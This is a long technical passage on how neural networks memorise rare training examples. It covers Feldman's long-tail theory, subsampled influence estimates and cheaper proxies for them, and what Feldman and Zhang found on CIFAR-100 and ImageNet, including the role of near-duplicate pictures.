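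The extra error caused by the cap falls linearly as $p$ rises. With 5,000 groups and 10,000 examples, the singletons have a total frequency of 8.8%. If the other examples raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 for every singleton, the extra error drops from 3.5 to 1.8 percentage points. It reaches zero at $p = 0.5$, because a learner can get half of the singletons' labels right without those examples and memorise the rest within the cap.

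The value of $p$ depends on how the labels of different groups are related. If similar groups tend to share a label, as Feldman's model allows, a picture of an owl from the side can help the learner label an owl seen from behind. If a separate coin toss sets each group's label, examples from other groups don't help. The value of $p$ also depends on what the learner can compute, since a label may follow a rule that no practical algorithm can find.

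For image classifiers, the learner's features have a similar effect. A network already trained on a much larger collection does not need to memorise the picture of the owl from behind if its representation places such pictures close to pictures of other birds. A rare picture can also be a new combination of features that the network has learned separately.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the pretrained network has more information and therefore a higher $p$. But it means that whether memorising an example is necessary depends on the learner, its dataset and its prior knowledge. Some labels, such as a stranger's birthday given only their name, will stay unpredictable however good the features become.

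Pretraining may also only move the memorisation to an earlier stage. Suppose the larger collection contained a single picture of an owl from behind, and the network learned from it what such owls look like. Removing a similar owl from the later, smaller training set would barely change the prediction, so that owl's memorisation score would be near zero, but removing the original picture from the larger collection might change the prediction completely. A low memorisation score in a pretrained network is therefore weak evidence that high accuracy is possible without memorisation, unless someone also measures the effect of the pretraining data.

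### What remains without coupling

The proof relies on subpopulation coupling, which means that a model that gets a training picture wrong also gets new pictures from the same group wrong. If the coupling is only partial, the extra error from not fitting the training picture shrinks roughly in proportion. Feldman also shows that if the coupling fails on a fraction $\delta$ of datasets, the bound weakens by at most $\delta$. Slight overlaps between groups have a similarly small effect. Heavy overlap, where the same picture could belong to groups with different labels, is harder to analyse, and he argues only informally that the same idea applies.

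Without coupling, the theorem gives no reason to fit the training picture. But a near-optimal learner must still label new owls from behind correctly, and if only one training example reveals their label, its predictions on the new owls must depend on that example. The argument for this influence on other pictures doesn't require coupling, which is needed only for the further claim that the learner must also label the training owl correctly.

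One could build a learner that uses the training owl to label all new owls but is designed to mislabel the training owl itself. Its memorisation score for that picture would be zero or below, even though its accuracy on new owls would depend entirely on that picture. No ordinary algorithm behaves like this, but the example shows that accuracy on rare groups requires training pictures to influence predictions on test pictures, and that the memorisation score is an indirect sign of that influence.

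### Why harmless fitting is not the same as necessary fitting

Theories of harmless interpolation examine how much fitting noisy labels increases a classifier's error. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, fits every training label. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with enough data, its error is at most twice the lowest possible. Later work found interpolating methods whose error approaches that minimum. But other methods do as well on the same problems without interpolating, so these results don't explain why the best practical classifiers fit their training labels.

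One proposed explanation for why models fit all their training data is that doing so makes training faster. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, provably converges faster on some simple problems if one model can fit every example. Feldman doubts that this is the main reason. Experiments from 2017 found little effect on how fast networks train, and nearest-neighbour methods and boosting (which combines many simple classifiers) tend to fit their training data without using gradient descent in this way.

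Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, suggest another possible reason why overfitting looks harmless. The people who assembled benchmarks such as ImageNet often left out pictures on which annotators disagreed, so the labels contain little noise to fit. The paper's main result shows that near-interpolation is necessary in a setting with no rare groups.

The setting is linear regression with more features than examples. Each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The weights are random, and the signal has variance 1. Cheng and colleagues ask how well an estimator can predict if its mean squared error on the training set must be at least some chosen amount. There is no cost until that amount passes the threshold

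$$\epsilon_\sigma^2 = \int \frac{\sigma^4}{s+\sigma^2}\, dH(s),$$

where $H$ describes how strongly the signal varies along different directions in the training data. Above the threshold, prediction gets worse, and the loss eventually grows at least in proportion to the training error.

With twice as many features as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002. An estimator given the true weights would have a training error of 0.01, because it would fit none of the noise. The best estimator that learns the weights from the data has a training error about 50 times smaller, so it fits nearly all of the noise.

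This follows from the integral, because in a direction where the signal has variance $s$, the best estimator keeps a fraction $s/(s+\sigma^2)$ of the variation in the labels. If the noise is weak, the estimator keeps nearly all the variation, including the noise, which it can't separate from the signal. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the threshold rises to about 56% of the noise variance, and the best estimator leaves much more of the variation unfitted.

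Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reaches the optimum without exact interpolation, and the interpolating solution with the smallest weights does slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues first prove their result for estimators that are linear in the labels, then extend it to essentially any estimator when the weights and the noise are Gaussian.

This supports a broader version of Feldman's idea, in which fitting is necessary because the data are too scarce to separate useful variation from noise, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. However, Cheng and colleagues define memorisation by low training error rather than by the effect of removing an example from the training set. Their result also concerns a linear model with random features, so it doesn't show which pictures an image classifier has to memorise.

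### When a model must store the example as well as the label

A memorised label can contain very little information, such as a single bit if there are two classes. Brown and colleagues' stronger result concerns the rest of the example. They measure how much someone who already knew the full data distribution would learn about the particular dataset from seeing the model, so general facts about the task don't count.

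In one of their tasks, each example has $d$ binary features. Each group fixes the values of a small random set of features, and the rest are set by coin toss for each example. If there are 10,000 features and each group fixes about 350, a new member of a group matches an earlier member on all 350 fixed features and about half of the others, or about 5,175 in total. An example from outside the group matches on about 5,000, give or take 50. One stored example is therefore enough to recognise new members, but only if the model keeps most of that example's features, because a single example doesn't reveal which ones are fixed.

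When many groups appear only once, any near-optimal learner has to store a number of bits proportional to $nd$, the size of the dataset. Most of these bits describe random features unrelated to the groups. With enough examples of each group, a learner could find the fixed features, and a few dozen of them would identify the group. Brown and colleagues also trained small classifiers on artificial data of this kind. By querying the trained models, they recovered on average more than 97% of the features of the singletons. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that such an attack will succeed on other models.

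Their bound counts only groups with a single training example, so it disappears once every group has several. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, avoid this limitation. In their basic task, a learner gets $n$ examples from one group and has to tell new members from unrelated points. The model's only information about a new member comes from the training examples, which resemble it only weakly. Each bit stored about the training data therefore provides at most a small fraction $\rho$ of a bit about the new member. Accurate classification needs a roughly constant amount of information about the new member, so the model must store at least about $1/\rho$ bits about the training data.

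This gives a minimum of about $d/n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of examples, for groups that follow a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution so widely spread that one example is just enough to recognise them. With 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 for ten. While $n$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$, a simple method comes close to this minimum by averaging the examples, which cancels some of the noise, and keeping only about $d/n$ coordinates.

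The rate depends on the kind of group. In the task with fixed features, the minimum falls by a factor of four with each additional example. In a binary version of the Gaussian task, it falls like $d/n$ at first. Once $n$ exceeds about $\sqrt{d}\log d$, a majority vote on each feature recovers the centre of the group almost exactly, so the model needs to retain almost nothing about individual examples.

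This kind of memorisation can occur even when memorisation scores are low. Suppose there are $k$ equally common groups with about $\log k$ examples each. Hardly any group has only one example, and removing one of several examples usually changes the prediction little, so typical scores can be near zero. But Feldman and colleagues show that for Gaussian groups, a model with useful accuracy has to store about $d/\log k$ bits for each group. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total is again proportional to the size of the dataset. So a network in which few labels count as memorised may still contain a lot of information about its training examples.

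Both papers use Feldman's formula for the expected frequency of a group seen $\ell$ times, which Assylbekov and Takhanov showed to be wrong in general. The results described here hold for equally common groups, where every frequency is exactly $1/N$ and the formula is correct, so only the extensions to unequal frequencies need checking.

A more serious limitation is that both proofs treat the groups as independent, so an example of one group doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their result to hold without this assumption if examples mix useful details with irrelevant ones and the learner can't tell which are which. Better features make it easier to tell them apart. For example, a network that had learned from other birds which details identify a species could keep those details of a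 rare owl and discard the rest.

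## How the effect of one training example is estimated

Testing the long-tail theory on a real network requires measuring memorisation scores and influences. Comparing one network trained with an example to one trained without it is not enough, because even networks trained on the same data disagree about some pictures if their random starting weights differ. Estimating a probability with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ training runs. Leave-one-out retraining repeats those runs for each of the $n$ examples, which takes about $n/\sigma^2$ runs in total. With 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 5 million runs. The CIFAR-100 network that Feldman and Zhang used took about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so 5 million runs would take about 2,300 years on that processor.

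In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, for single training examples that affect single test examples, and found none. Feldman and Zhang later used a method that needed less computation and found a few dozen such pairs in MNIST that the earlier search had missed.

### One set of models for every example

The cheaper method, their Algorithm 1, leaves out many examples at a time. It draws $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ examples, and trains one model on each subset. For any example $i$, some of these models trained on it and the rest did not. The estimated influence of $i$ on a test example $j$ is the difference in accuracy between the two groups:

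$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}_m(i,j) = \Pr_k[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i\in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i\notin I_k],$$

where $I_k$ is the subset used to train model $h_k$. Putting example $i$ itself in place of the test example gives its estimated memorisation score. The saving comes from reusing the same $t$ models for every $i$ and every $j$.

The table shows an invented run with six models, two training pictures (an owl from behind and a robin), and a test picture of another owl from behind.

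| Model | Trained on the owl | Trained on the robin | Training owl correct | Robin correct | Test owl correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | no |

All four models trained on the owl label it correctly, as does one of the other two, so its memorisation estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The robin's is 1 − 1 = 0. Three of the four models trained on the owl also label the test owl correctly, and neither of the other two does, so the training owl's influence on the test owl is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. The robin's influence on the test owl is 2/4 − 1/2 = 0.

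The robin's estimated influence on the training owl is 3/4 − 1 = −0.25, but this is a coincidence. Only model 5 gets the training owl wrong, and it happened to train on the robin but not the owl. Such coincidences even out over thousands of random subsets, for the same reason that random assignment works in a clinical trial.

Feldman and Zhang set $m = 0.7n$. A larger $m$ would bring the estimate closer to leave-one-out retraining on the full dataset, but fewer models would be trained without a given example. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 train on a given example and about 1,200 train without it.

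### How large the errors are

Let $\mathrm{infl}_m$ be the average influence of example $i$ over random subsets of size $m$, and $\mu_i$ the estimate of it. Lemma 2.1 shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{infl}_m-\mu_i)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p=\min\Big(\frac mn,\,1-\frac mn\Big).$$

The first two terms bound the sampling variance of the two accuracies. The third covers the unlikely case that far too few subsets contain the example or far too few omit it. The bound depends on the size of the dataset only through the fraction $m/n$, so a dataset of a million examples needs no more runs than one of a thousand if $m/n$ is the same.

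When $m = 0.7n$, $p$ is 0.3, the first two terms add up to about $4.76/t$, and the third is negligible. By this calculation, the standard deviation is at most about 0.035 with the 4,000 runs used for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and at most about 0.05 with the 2,000 used for ImageNet.

Actual errors should be smaller. The proof uses half of the models to estimate each accuracy and allows for only half the expected number of those being usable. The implementation uses every model for both accuracies. Correcting for this halves the figures to about 0.017 and 0.024 for a picture that models classify correctly half the time. For a picture they classify correctly 95% of the time, the standard deviation is below 0.01 with 4,000 runs.

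### Thresholds and selection bias

Feldman and Zhang then searched for high-influence pairs, which they define as a training example and a test example of the same class where the training example's memorisation estimate is at least 0.25 and its estimated influence on the test example is at least 0.15. They require the same class because the theory explains only improvements within a subpopulation and the restriction removes some noise. Even with only same-class pairs, there are about 5 million candidates in CIFAR-100 and about 64 million in ImageNet.

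In a search on this scale, the estimates just above the threshold tend to be too high. An error of +0.02 can lift a pair with a true influence of 0.13 over the threshold, and an error of −0.02 can drop a pair with a true influence of 0.17 below it. Weak influences far outnumber strong ones, so errors move more pairs above the threshold than below it.

To see how much this mattered, they ran the whole procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. The shared pairs made up about 70% of all the pairs selected in at least one run. This high overlap was part of the reason they chose a threshold of 0.15, since the agreement was clearly worse around 0.1.

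The pairs that failed to recur probably had a real influence close to 0.15 and were not flukes. With 2,000 models, the error bound puts 0.15 at least six standard deviations from zero, so even among 5 million pairs with no influence, none would be expected to exceed 0.15 by chance. About a hundred could exceed 0.1. Feldman and Zhang used the same thresholds for ImageNet but did not report a repeat run there.

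The exact value of the memorisation threshold is a convention, and it requires less care to choose because each training example has only one estimate and many of these estimates are large.

### What changes when the subsets are smaller

A repeatable estimate can still differ from the leave-one-out value. $\mathrm{infl}_m$ measures an example's effect when training on 70% of the data, where rare groups have even fewer examples. If the full dataset contains two pictures of owls seen from behind, removing one may change nothing, because the network can still learn how to label such pictures from the other. But a random 70% subset omits the second picture about 30% of the time, and the network then has to memorise the first one's label.

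A simple model shows the size of this effect. In it, a network labels members of a group correctly if it trained on at least one of them, and incorrectly otherwise. An example's score is then the chance that the training subset contains no other member of its group.

| Training examples in the group | Leave-one-out | 70% subsets | 50% subsets | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
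| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.25, both owls in a group of two count as memorised, although each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences, but in this model that is right for singletons and wrong for pairs. Training on subsets also raises the average memorisation score, which equals the generalisation gap at the size of dataset used for training. Their CIFAR-100 network had a test accuracy of about 76% when trained on everything and 72.3% when trained on the subsets, so its average score should be nearly 0.04 higher on the subsets. The estimates are still a reasonable test of the theory, which applies to a dataset of 35,000 pictures as well as to one of 50,000, but some of the examples that Feldman and Zhang identify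 as memorised are not singletons in the full dataset.

The last column of the table gives the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the participants. Researchers use it to price training data. Feldman and Zhang remark that their estimate at $m = n/2$ is closely related to it. They argue that the Shapley value averages an example's contribution over all subsets, nearly all of which contain about half the data. That average is a different measure, the Banzhaf value, for which *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) derives the figures in the 50% column. The Shapley value gives each subset *size* equal weight, as the formula in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) shows, so small subsets count for much more than in the Banzhaf value. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes the Shapley value as the subsampled influence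 averaged over all values of $m/n$. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for a group of two and diverge as groups grow.

The Shapley value shares credit between duplicate examples, which is a drawback for measuring memorisation. If two people supply the same useful picture, it is fair to pay both of them. But neither picture is necessary when the other is present, so each should score zero for memorisation. Usynin and colleagues report a similar argument for preferring leave-one-out influence for measuring memorisation. Ilyas and colleagues add that small subsets spread the credit for a prediction over large groups of training examples, while large subsets are better at isolating the few that an atypical picture depends on. For both reasons, 70% is a better choice than 50%, despite the extra noise.

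Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, compared subsampled estimates with leave-one-out scores for 150 CIFAR-100 pictures. They trained 250 networks on random halves of the data, for which Lemma 2.1 bounds the standard deviation of the estimates at about 0.13. The estimates and the leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.71. The leave-one-out scores were also noisy, since each came from one network trained without the picture and one trained on all the data. Such noise lowers the correlation, so the true agreement is probably closer than these figures suggest.

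Becker and colleagues recomputed the scores on CIFAR-100 with a different network and argue that the scores measure generalisation, not memorisation. When a network fits almost every training label, the first term is close to 1, so the scores vary only with the second term, which is the accuracy on a picture when it is absent from training. Feldman and Zhang had already noted this. The description is fair for networks that fit every label, but if something prevents a network from fitting a label, the first term and the score both drop, even though the label is no easier to predict.

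### Cheaper proxies

Thousands of training runs are feasible for CIFAR-100 but not for large models, so researchers have proposed many substitutes. The least demanding need only one training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one of these, cumulative sample loss, as an efficient proxy for the memorisation score. It is an example's average loss over all passes through the data. Kozal and colleagues instead record the training step after which the network never gets the example wrong. This step had a correlation of 0.81 with their subsampled estimates, but a much weaker one with their leave-one-out scores. Such proxies identify hard examples but don't measure their influence on other pictures, so they can't show whether memorising a hard example was useful.

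Influence functions do estimate effects on other examples, and they need only one trained model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from classical statistics to deep networks in 2017. The approximation is

$$\ell(z;\theta_{-i})-\ell(z;\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i),$$

where the left-hand side is the rise in the loss on example $z$ after removing training example $z_i$. Each gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which a change of weights raises that example's loss fastest, and $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss. If the two gradients point the same way after the correction for curvature, training on $z_i$ has helped with $z$. The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of deep networks. Usynin and colleagues cite studies in which influence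 functions correlated poorly with leave-one-out retraining, apparently more so in larger and deeper networks, and in 2023 they recommended retraining to anyone who could afford it.

Other gradient methods simplify this formula. Gradient tracing, known as TracIn, omits the Hessian and adds up the products of the two gradients at checkpoints saved during training. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, projects the gradients into fewer dimensions, where the correction for curvature is manageable.

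Datamodels also estimate the effect of individual training examples, but they require more computation than Algorithm 1. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. For each picture, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a network's output from which training examples it was trained on. They prove that on random halves, with enough models, Feldman and Zhang's estimates are rescaled coefficients of such a regression, fitted by ordinary least squares to whether the network labelled the picture correctly.

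Those estimates are poor predictors of what happens on a new subset. With 25,000 networks, their rank correlation with the actual outcomes was only 0.03. A regression that sets most weights to zero and predicts the network's margin of confidence reached 0.32 with 100,000 networks. The first correlation is so low because errors accumulate. Each influence estimate has an error of at most about 0.006, but a prediction for a random half of the data adds up about 25,000 estimates, which gives a total error of roughly 0.7 on a probability between 0 and 1. Estimates can therefore be accurate enough to identify individual influences of 0.15 even when their sum is useless as a prediction.

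### Recent tests against retraining

Most tests of proxies since then use the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the summed scores of random subsets and the outputs of models retrained on those subsets. They test sums because the effect of removing one example is so noisy that it has to be averaged over many training runs, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. In online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own trial and error, *RL-IF* (2026) found the signal from single examples too weak for a reliable test and used groups of 4,096 records.

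Summing assumes that removing a group of examples has roughly the same effect as the individual removals added together, as *Bergson* (2026), a guide to a software library for these methods, states explicitly. This assumption fails for two images of owls seen from behind, because removing either one alone has no effect, while removing both leaves the network unable to recognise the whole group. A high score on random subsets is therefore only indirect evidence that a method estimates the effects of rare examples correctly.

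The proxies had mixed results in the group tests. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compared several on CIFAR-10, and all of them did better when the set of training examples under study was smaller. In *RL-IF*, gradient tracing did substantially worse than a method that follows an example's effects through later training.

*LoRIF* (2026) includes one of the few tests on single examples. It trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text, then retrained it with each of 50 passages removed in turn. Repeating this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 runs. Two methods based on projected gradients had average rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 with the measured effects. Their rankings are informative, but a researcher who used them to decide which individual passages mattered would often be wrong.

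The estimates were more accurate for the passages ranked highest and lowest. Out of 232,585 passages, removing the 128 ranked most helpful for a test passage raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) on that passage by about 0.9 on average. Removing the 128 ranked lowest reduced it by less than 0.1. The experiment used only ten test passages, and because it removed 128 passages at a time, it doesn't show that any one of them had a large effect.

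*LoRIF* also tried the simplest proxy, picking the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the test example's. On a model with 7 billion parameters, another language model judged these examples more relevant than those from one of the gradient methods, 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But one further training step on them raised the probability of the target text far less, with a score of 0.14 against 0.55. This test somewhat favours gradient methods because it consists of a gradient step, but the gap is wide enough that similar representations are weak evidence that one example influenced the prediction on the other.

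## What influence estimates found in image and text classifiers

Feldman and Zhang ran their estimator on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in 2020. On the two harder datasets, networks memorised many labels. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures (36%) had memorisation scores above 0.25, and in ImageNet about 32% had scores of at least 0.3. They judged by eye that pictures with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those near 1 were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling errors. The theory predicts such a mixture, but the scores alone don't show whether fitting these labels improved accuracy on new pictures.

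### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang first removed every training example with a score above some threshold, retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of pictures with scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random 32%. They think random removal probably lowered accuracy less because most pictures in a random sample are easy, so the network loses little without them.

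The memorised pictures therefore contributed only slightly more to accuracy than average. Divided among about 410,000 pictures, 3.4 points is roughly $0.1/n$ each, a tenth of an atypical example's contribution in the theory. The removed pictures also included outliers and mislabelled pictures, which do not improve accuracy and can reduce it, so a low average is unsurprising.

A more serious weakness is that the test isn't specific to long-tailed data. If the boundary between two classes depends mainly on the hard examples near it, removing those will reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, even if no group is rare.

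### Training pictures that affect particular test pictures

The theory also predicts that if memorising the only training example from a rare group raises accuracy on that group, then accuracy on many test examples should depend markedly on a training example, and most of those test examples should depend on only one. Using the thresholds above (0.25 for memorisation and 0.15 for influence), Feldman and Zhang found the following high-influence pairs.

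| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test examples affected | Share of the test set | Affected by a single training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In each dataset, roughly nine in ten or more of the affected test examples depend on a single training example. This is partly an effect of the thresholds. In the previous section's simple model, two interchangeable training pictures would both pass the thresholds but three would not, so the table omits any test picture that relies on three. The counts show that dependence on one picture is much more common than dependence on two, but not how common dependence on slightly larger groups is.

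MNIST has few pairs because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. In related work from 2025, Kozal and colleagues found that the average memorisation score and the share of examples scoring above 0.25 both rose with the number of classes, including on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Since the average score equals the generalisation gap, the gap also widens as classes are added.

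Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with three other architectures, using 2,000 models for each, and found similar sets of memorised examples and pairs. The sets differed more when the networks differed more in accuracy.

Artificial data offer a useful check because researchers can choose which groups are rare. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models to predict the sum of several digits, with the digit 9 made rare. It measured memorisation by how much an example's loss rose when that example was left out of training, so scores can exceed 1. Examples containing a 9 had an average score of 2.41 and a maximum of 80.38, and every highly memorised example occurred only once in the training set. This agrees with the theory's account of singletons. However, the experiment gives scores only for the rare digit, so they cannot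 be compared with scores for common digits.

### Retraining without the influential pictures

The strongest evidence comes from a retraining test on CIFAR-100. The 1,015 pairs contain 964 distinct training pictures, which is under 2% of the training set. Feldman and Zhang trained networks with and without these pictures, across 100 random runs. Removing them lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, a drop of 2.54 points. In the published version the drop is 2.46 points, which Feldman and Zhang compare to the effect of removing 11,000 random examples.

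On the 888 affected test pictures, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the overall 2.54-point drop. On the other 9,112 test pictures, it fell by less than 0.2 points. These training pictures therefore helped almost exclusively the test pictures that the estimates had identified. Subpopulation coupling would produce this pattern, which the explanation based on hard examples near a class boundary predicts less directly.

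Even without the influential pictures, the networks labelled 45% of the affected test pictures correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes. The rest of the training set therefore contains a good deal of information about these labels. Feldman's numerical examples assume that it contains none, so they overstate how much accuracy a network would lose here by failing to memorise.

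Feldman and Zhang chose the 964 training pictures for their effect on the same 10,000 test pictures that they used to measure the drop in accuracy. Removing them would probably lower accuracy less on a fresh test set. If a group makes up one in 50,000 of all pictures, a test set of 10,000 has only about an 18% chance of containing a member. The rare groups in a fresh test set would therefore mostly be different ones, and accuracy on them would depend on other training pictures. The drop of 2.4 points is better read as an estimate of how much accuracy depends on single memorised pictures in general than as a measure of how much these 964 contribute.

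### Why most memorised pictures appear in no pair

The 964 pictures are 5.3% of the 18,099 with scores above 0.25. In ImageNet, at most 0.4% of the pictures with scores of at least 0.3 belong to a detected pair. On their own, these figures suggest that most of the labels networks memorise bring no benefit.

The size of the test sets explains part of this. If each useful group has a frequency of $1/n$ and the CIFAR-100 test set contains a member of only 18% of these groups, 964 detections imply about 5,300 useful memorised pictures, or 29% of the total. The ImageNet test set is only a twenty-fifth the size of the training set, and the same calculation gives at most about 43,000 pictures, or a tenth of those with high scores. These estimates would be lower if the groups were more common than $1/n$ and higher if they were rarer. A memorised picture can also help in ways that the search does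 not count, such as slightly raising accuracy on several test pictures or helping with a picture from another class.

The theory predicts that many of the remaining labels are useless. In the example with two frequencies, about 73% of the labels that the best learner fits contribute almost nothing to its accuracy. So the low share of detected pairs doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support it much either, since almost any share would fit some long-tailed distribution.

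Doubling the CIFAR-100 test set would help show whether most of the undetected training pictures are outliers or belong to groups with frequencies near $1/n$. The number of detected training pictures should rise by about 80% if most belong to such groups, and by much less if they are outliers.

### Near-duplicate pictures

Even if each rare group has only a small chance of appearing in the test set, thousands of such groups will produce hundreds of matches between training and test examples. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Feldman and Zhang was therefore mistaken to argue that a truly rare training example should hardly ever have a match in the test set. The reviewer attributed the matches to near-identical pictures in the datasets, which a random split sometimes divides between the training and test sets. Whether the actual matches are near-duplicates has to be checked in the data.

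Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, especially in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4. In those pairs, the training and test images look very similar, but in most cases they don't come from the same set of photographs.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for duplicates directly. They trained a small network, used its internal features to match each test picture to the closest training picture, and had one person inspect the closest matches. In CIFAR-100, 891 of the 10,000 test pictures had a duplicate in the training set, usually the same photograph with different processing. A standard network mislabelled 2.9% of these, compared with 26.1% of the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the error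 of six networks rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

The 888 affected test pictures can't be the same as the 891 duplicates, though the counts are nearly equal. Even with the full training set, Feldman and Zhang's networks mislabelled about 28% of the affected pictures, or about 247. The 2.9% error on the duplicates amounts to about 26 pictures. If Feldman and Zhang's networks have a similar error rate on the duplicates, at least 220 of the affected pictures are not on Barz and Denzler's list. The real number is probably well above that, since the networks must also label many pictures without duplicates correctly.

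A rough calculation also suggests that the clearest duplicates account for at most about half of the loss in the retraining result. The networks lost about 240 correct answers on the affected pictures. If fewer than a fifth of the CIFAR-100 influences exceed 0.4, more than 810 pairs have influences between 0.15 and 0.4, and these should account for at least 120 of the lost answers. But the share above 0.4 could be higher in CIFAR-100 than in the three datasets combined, which would weaken this conclusion.

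The number of duplicates also depends on the definition. Barz and Denzler found training duplicates for 286 CIFAR-10 test pictures, or 2.9%. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues asked annotators whether a test picture came from the same scene as any of ten candidate training pictures. A majority said yes for roughly 10% of the test set. Under a definition this broad, duplicates are hard to distinguish from a rare subpopulation, since two photographs of the same owl on the same evening could be either.

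Near-duplicates satisfy the theorem's definition of a rare group, and memorising one raises benchmark accuracy. But they often recur only because of how people assembled the dataset, and a classifier in use may never receive another frame from the same photo session. The retraining test is therefore good evidence about accuracy on CIFAR-100 but weaker evidence about accuracy on independently collected pictures. Repeating the test on Barz and Denzler's duplicate-free test set would largely show whether the gain depends on near-duplicates, but Feldman and Zhang did not do this.

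### Memorising a group of examples

The same reviewer proposed a memorisation score for a whole group, defined as the probability that a network labels every member correctly after training with the group, minus that probability after training without it. The reviewer argued that if a high group score also counts as memorisation, memorisation isn't limited to the long tail.

The difficulty with this proposal is that common groups would have high scores too. A network trained without robins will probably mislabel them, so for large groups the score measures ordinary learning from examples. In addition, Feldman's theorem already has terms for groups with several training examples.

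The reviewer's point is stronger for groups of perhaps three to a few dozen pictures, whose combined influence individual scores can miss. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) searched text classifiers' training data for sets of examples whose removal would flip a prediction. The search returned a set for about 80% of test film reviews but only about 10% of test essays. For many test texts, removing a few tens of examples was enough to flip the prediction, including some confident predictions.

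Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 1,280 pictures from CIFAR-10 and retrained the networks. They predicted the effect on a test picture by adding up the removed pictures' regression weights, and the predictions correlated at 0.96 with the measured effects. Adding the weights works even for two interchangeable pictures, because each picture gets half the credit when the weights are estimated on random halves of the data.

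*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) shows that duplicates in training data can hide memorisation. Texts with near-duplicates had an average self-influence of 0.495, compared with 1.410 for unique texts (the measure can exceed 1). Yet the texts with near-duplicates were easier to extract from the model. For one such text, the five largest influences came from the text itself and its four near-duplicates. Counts of individually memorised examples therefore understate how far models depend on small groups of training examples. This finding concerns labels that several examples support, so it adds to Feldman's theory without contradicting it.

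### Removing an example and declining to fit it

Feldman's theorem concerns a learner that has an example but doesn't fit its label, whereas the removal tests take the example away. This makes no difference in his model without features, because the learner can only guess the label of a rare point in either case. In a network, a training picture can affect predictions even if the network never classifies it correctly. If a penalty stops a network from fully fitting the picture of an owl from behind, training on it might still raise the probability of a correct answer on similar owls from 20% to 40%. Removing the picture would lose that gain too, so the removal test would overstate how much accuracy is lost by not fitting it. The test could also understate the loss if the penalty damages features that the network uses for other pictures.

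The removal tests show that accuracy on some test pictures depends on individual training pictures. But they don't test coupling separately, so they can't show that the network must also label those training pictures correctly.

In a 2026 experiment, Becker and colleagues kept every training example but used their penalty to block memorisation. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training pictures. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures. On larger classes, the penalty sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes didn't.

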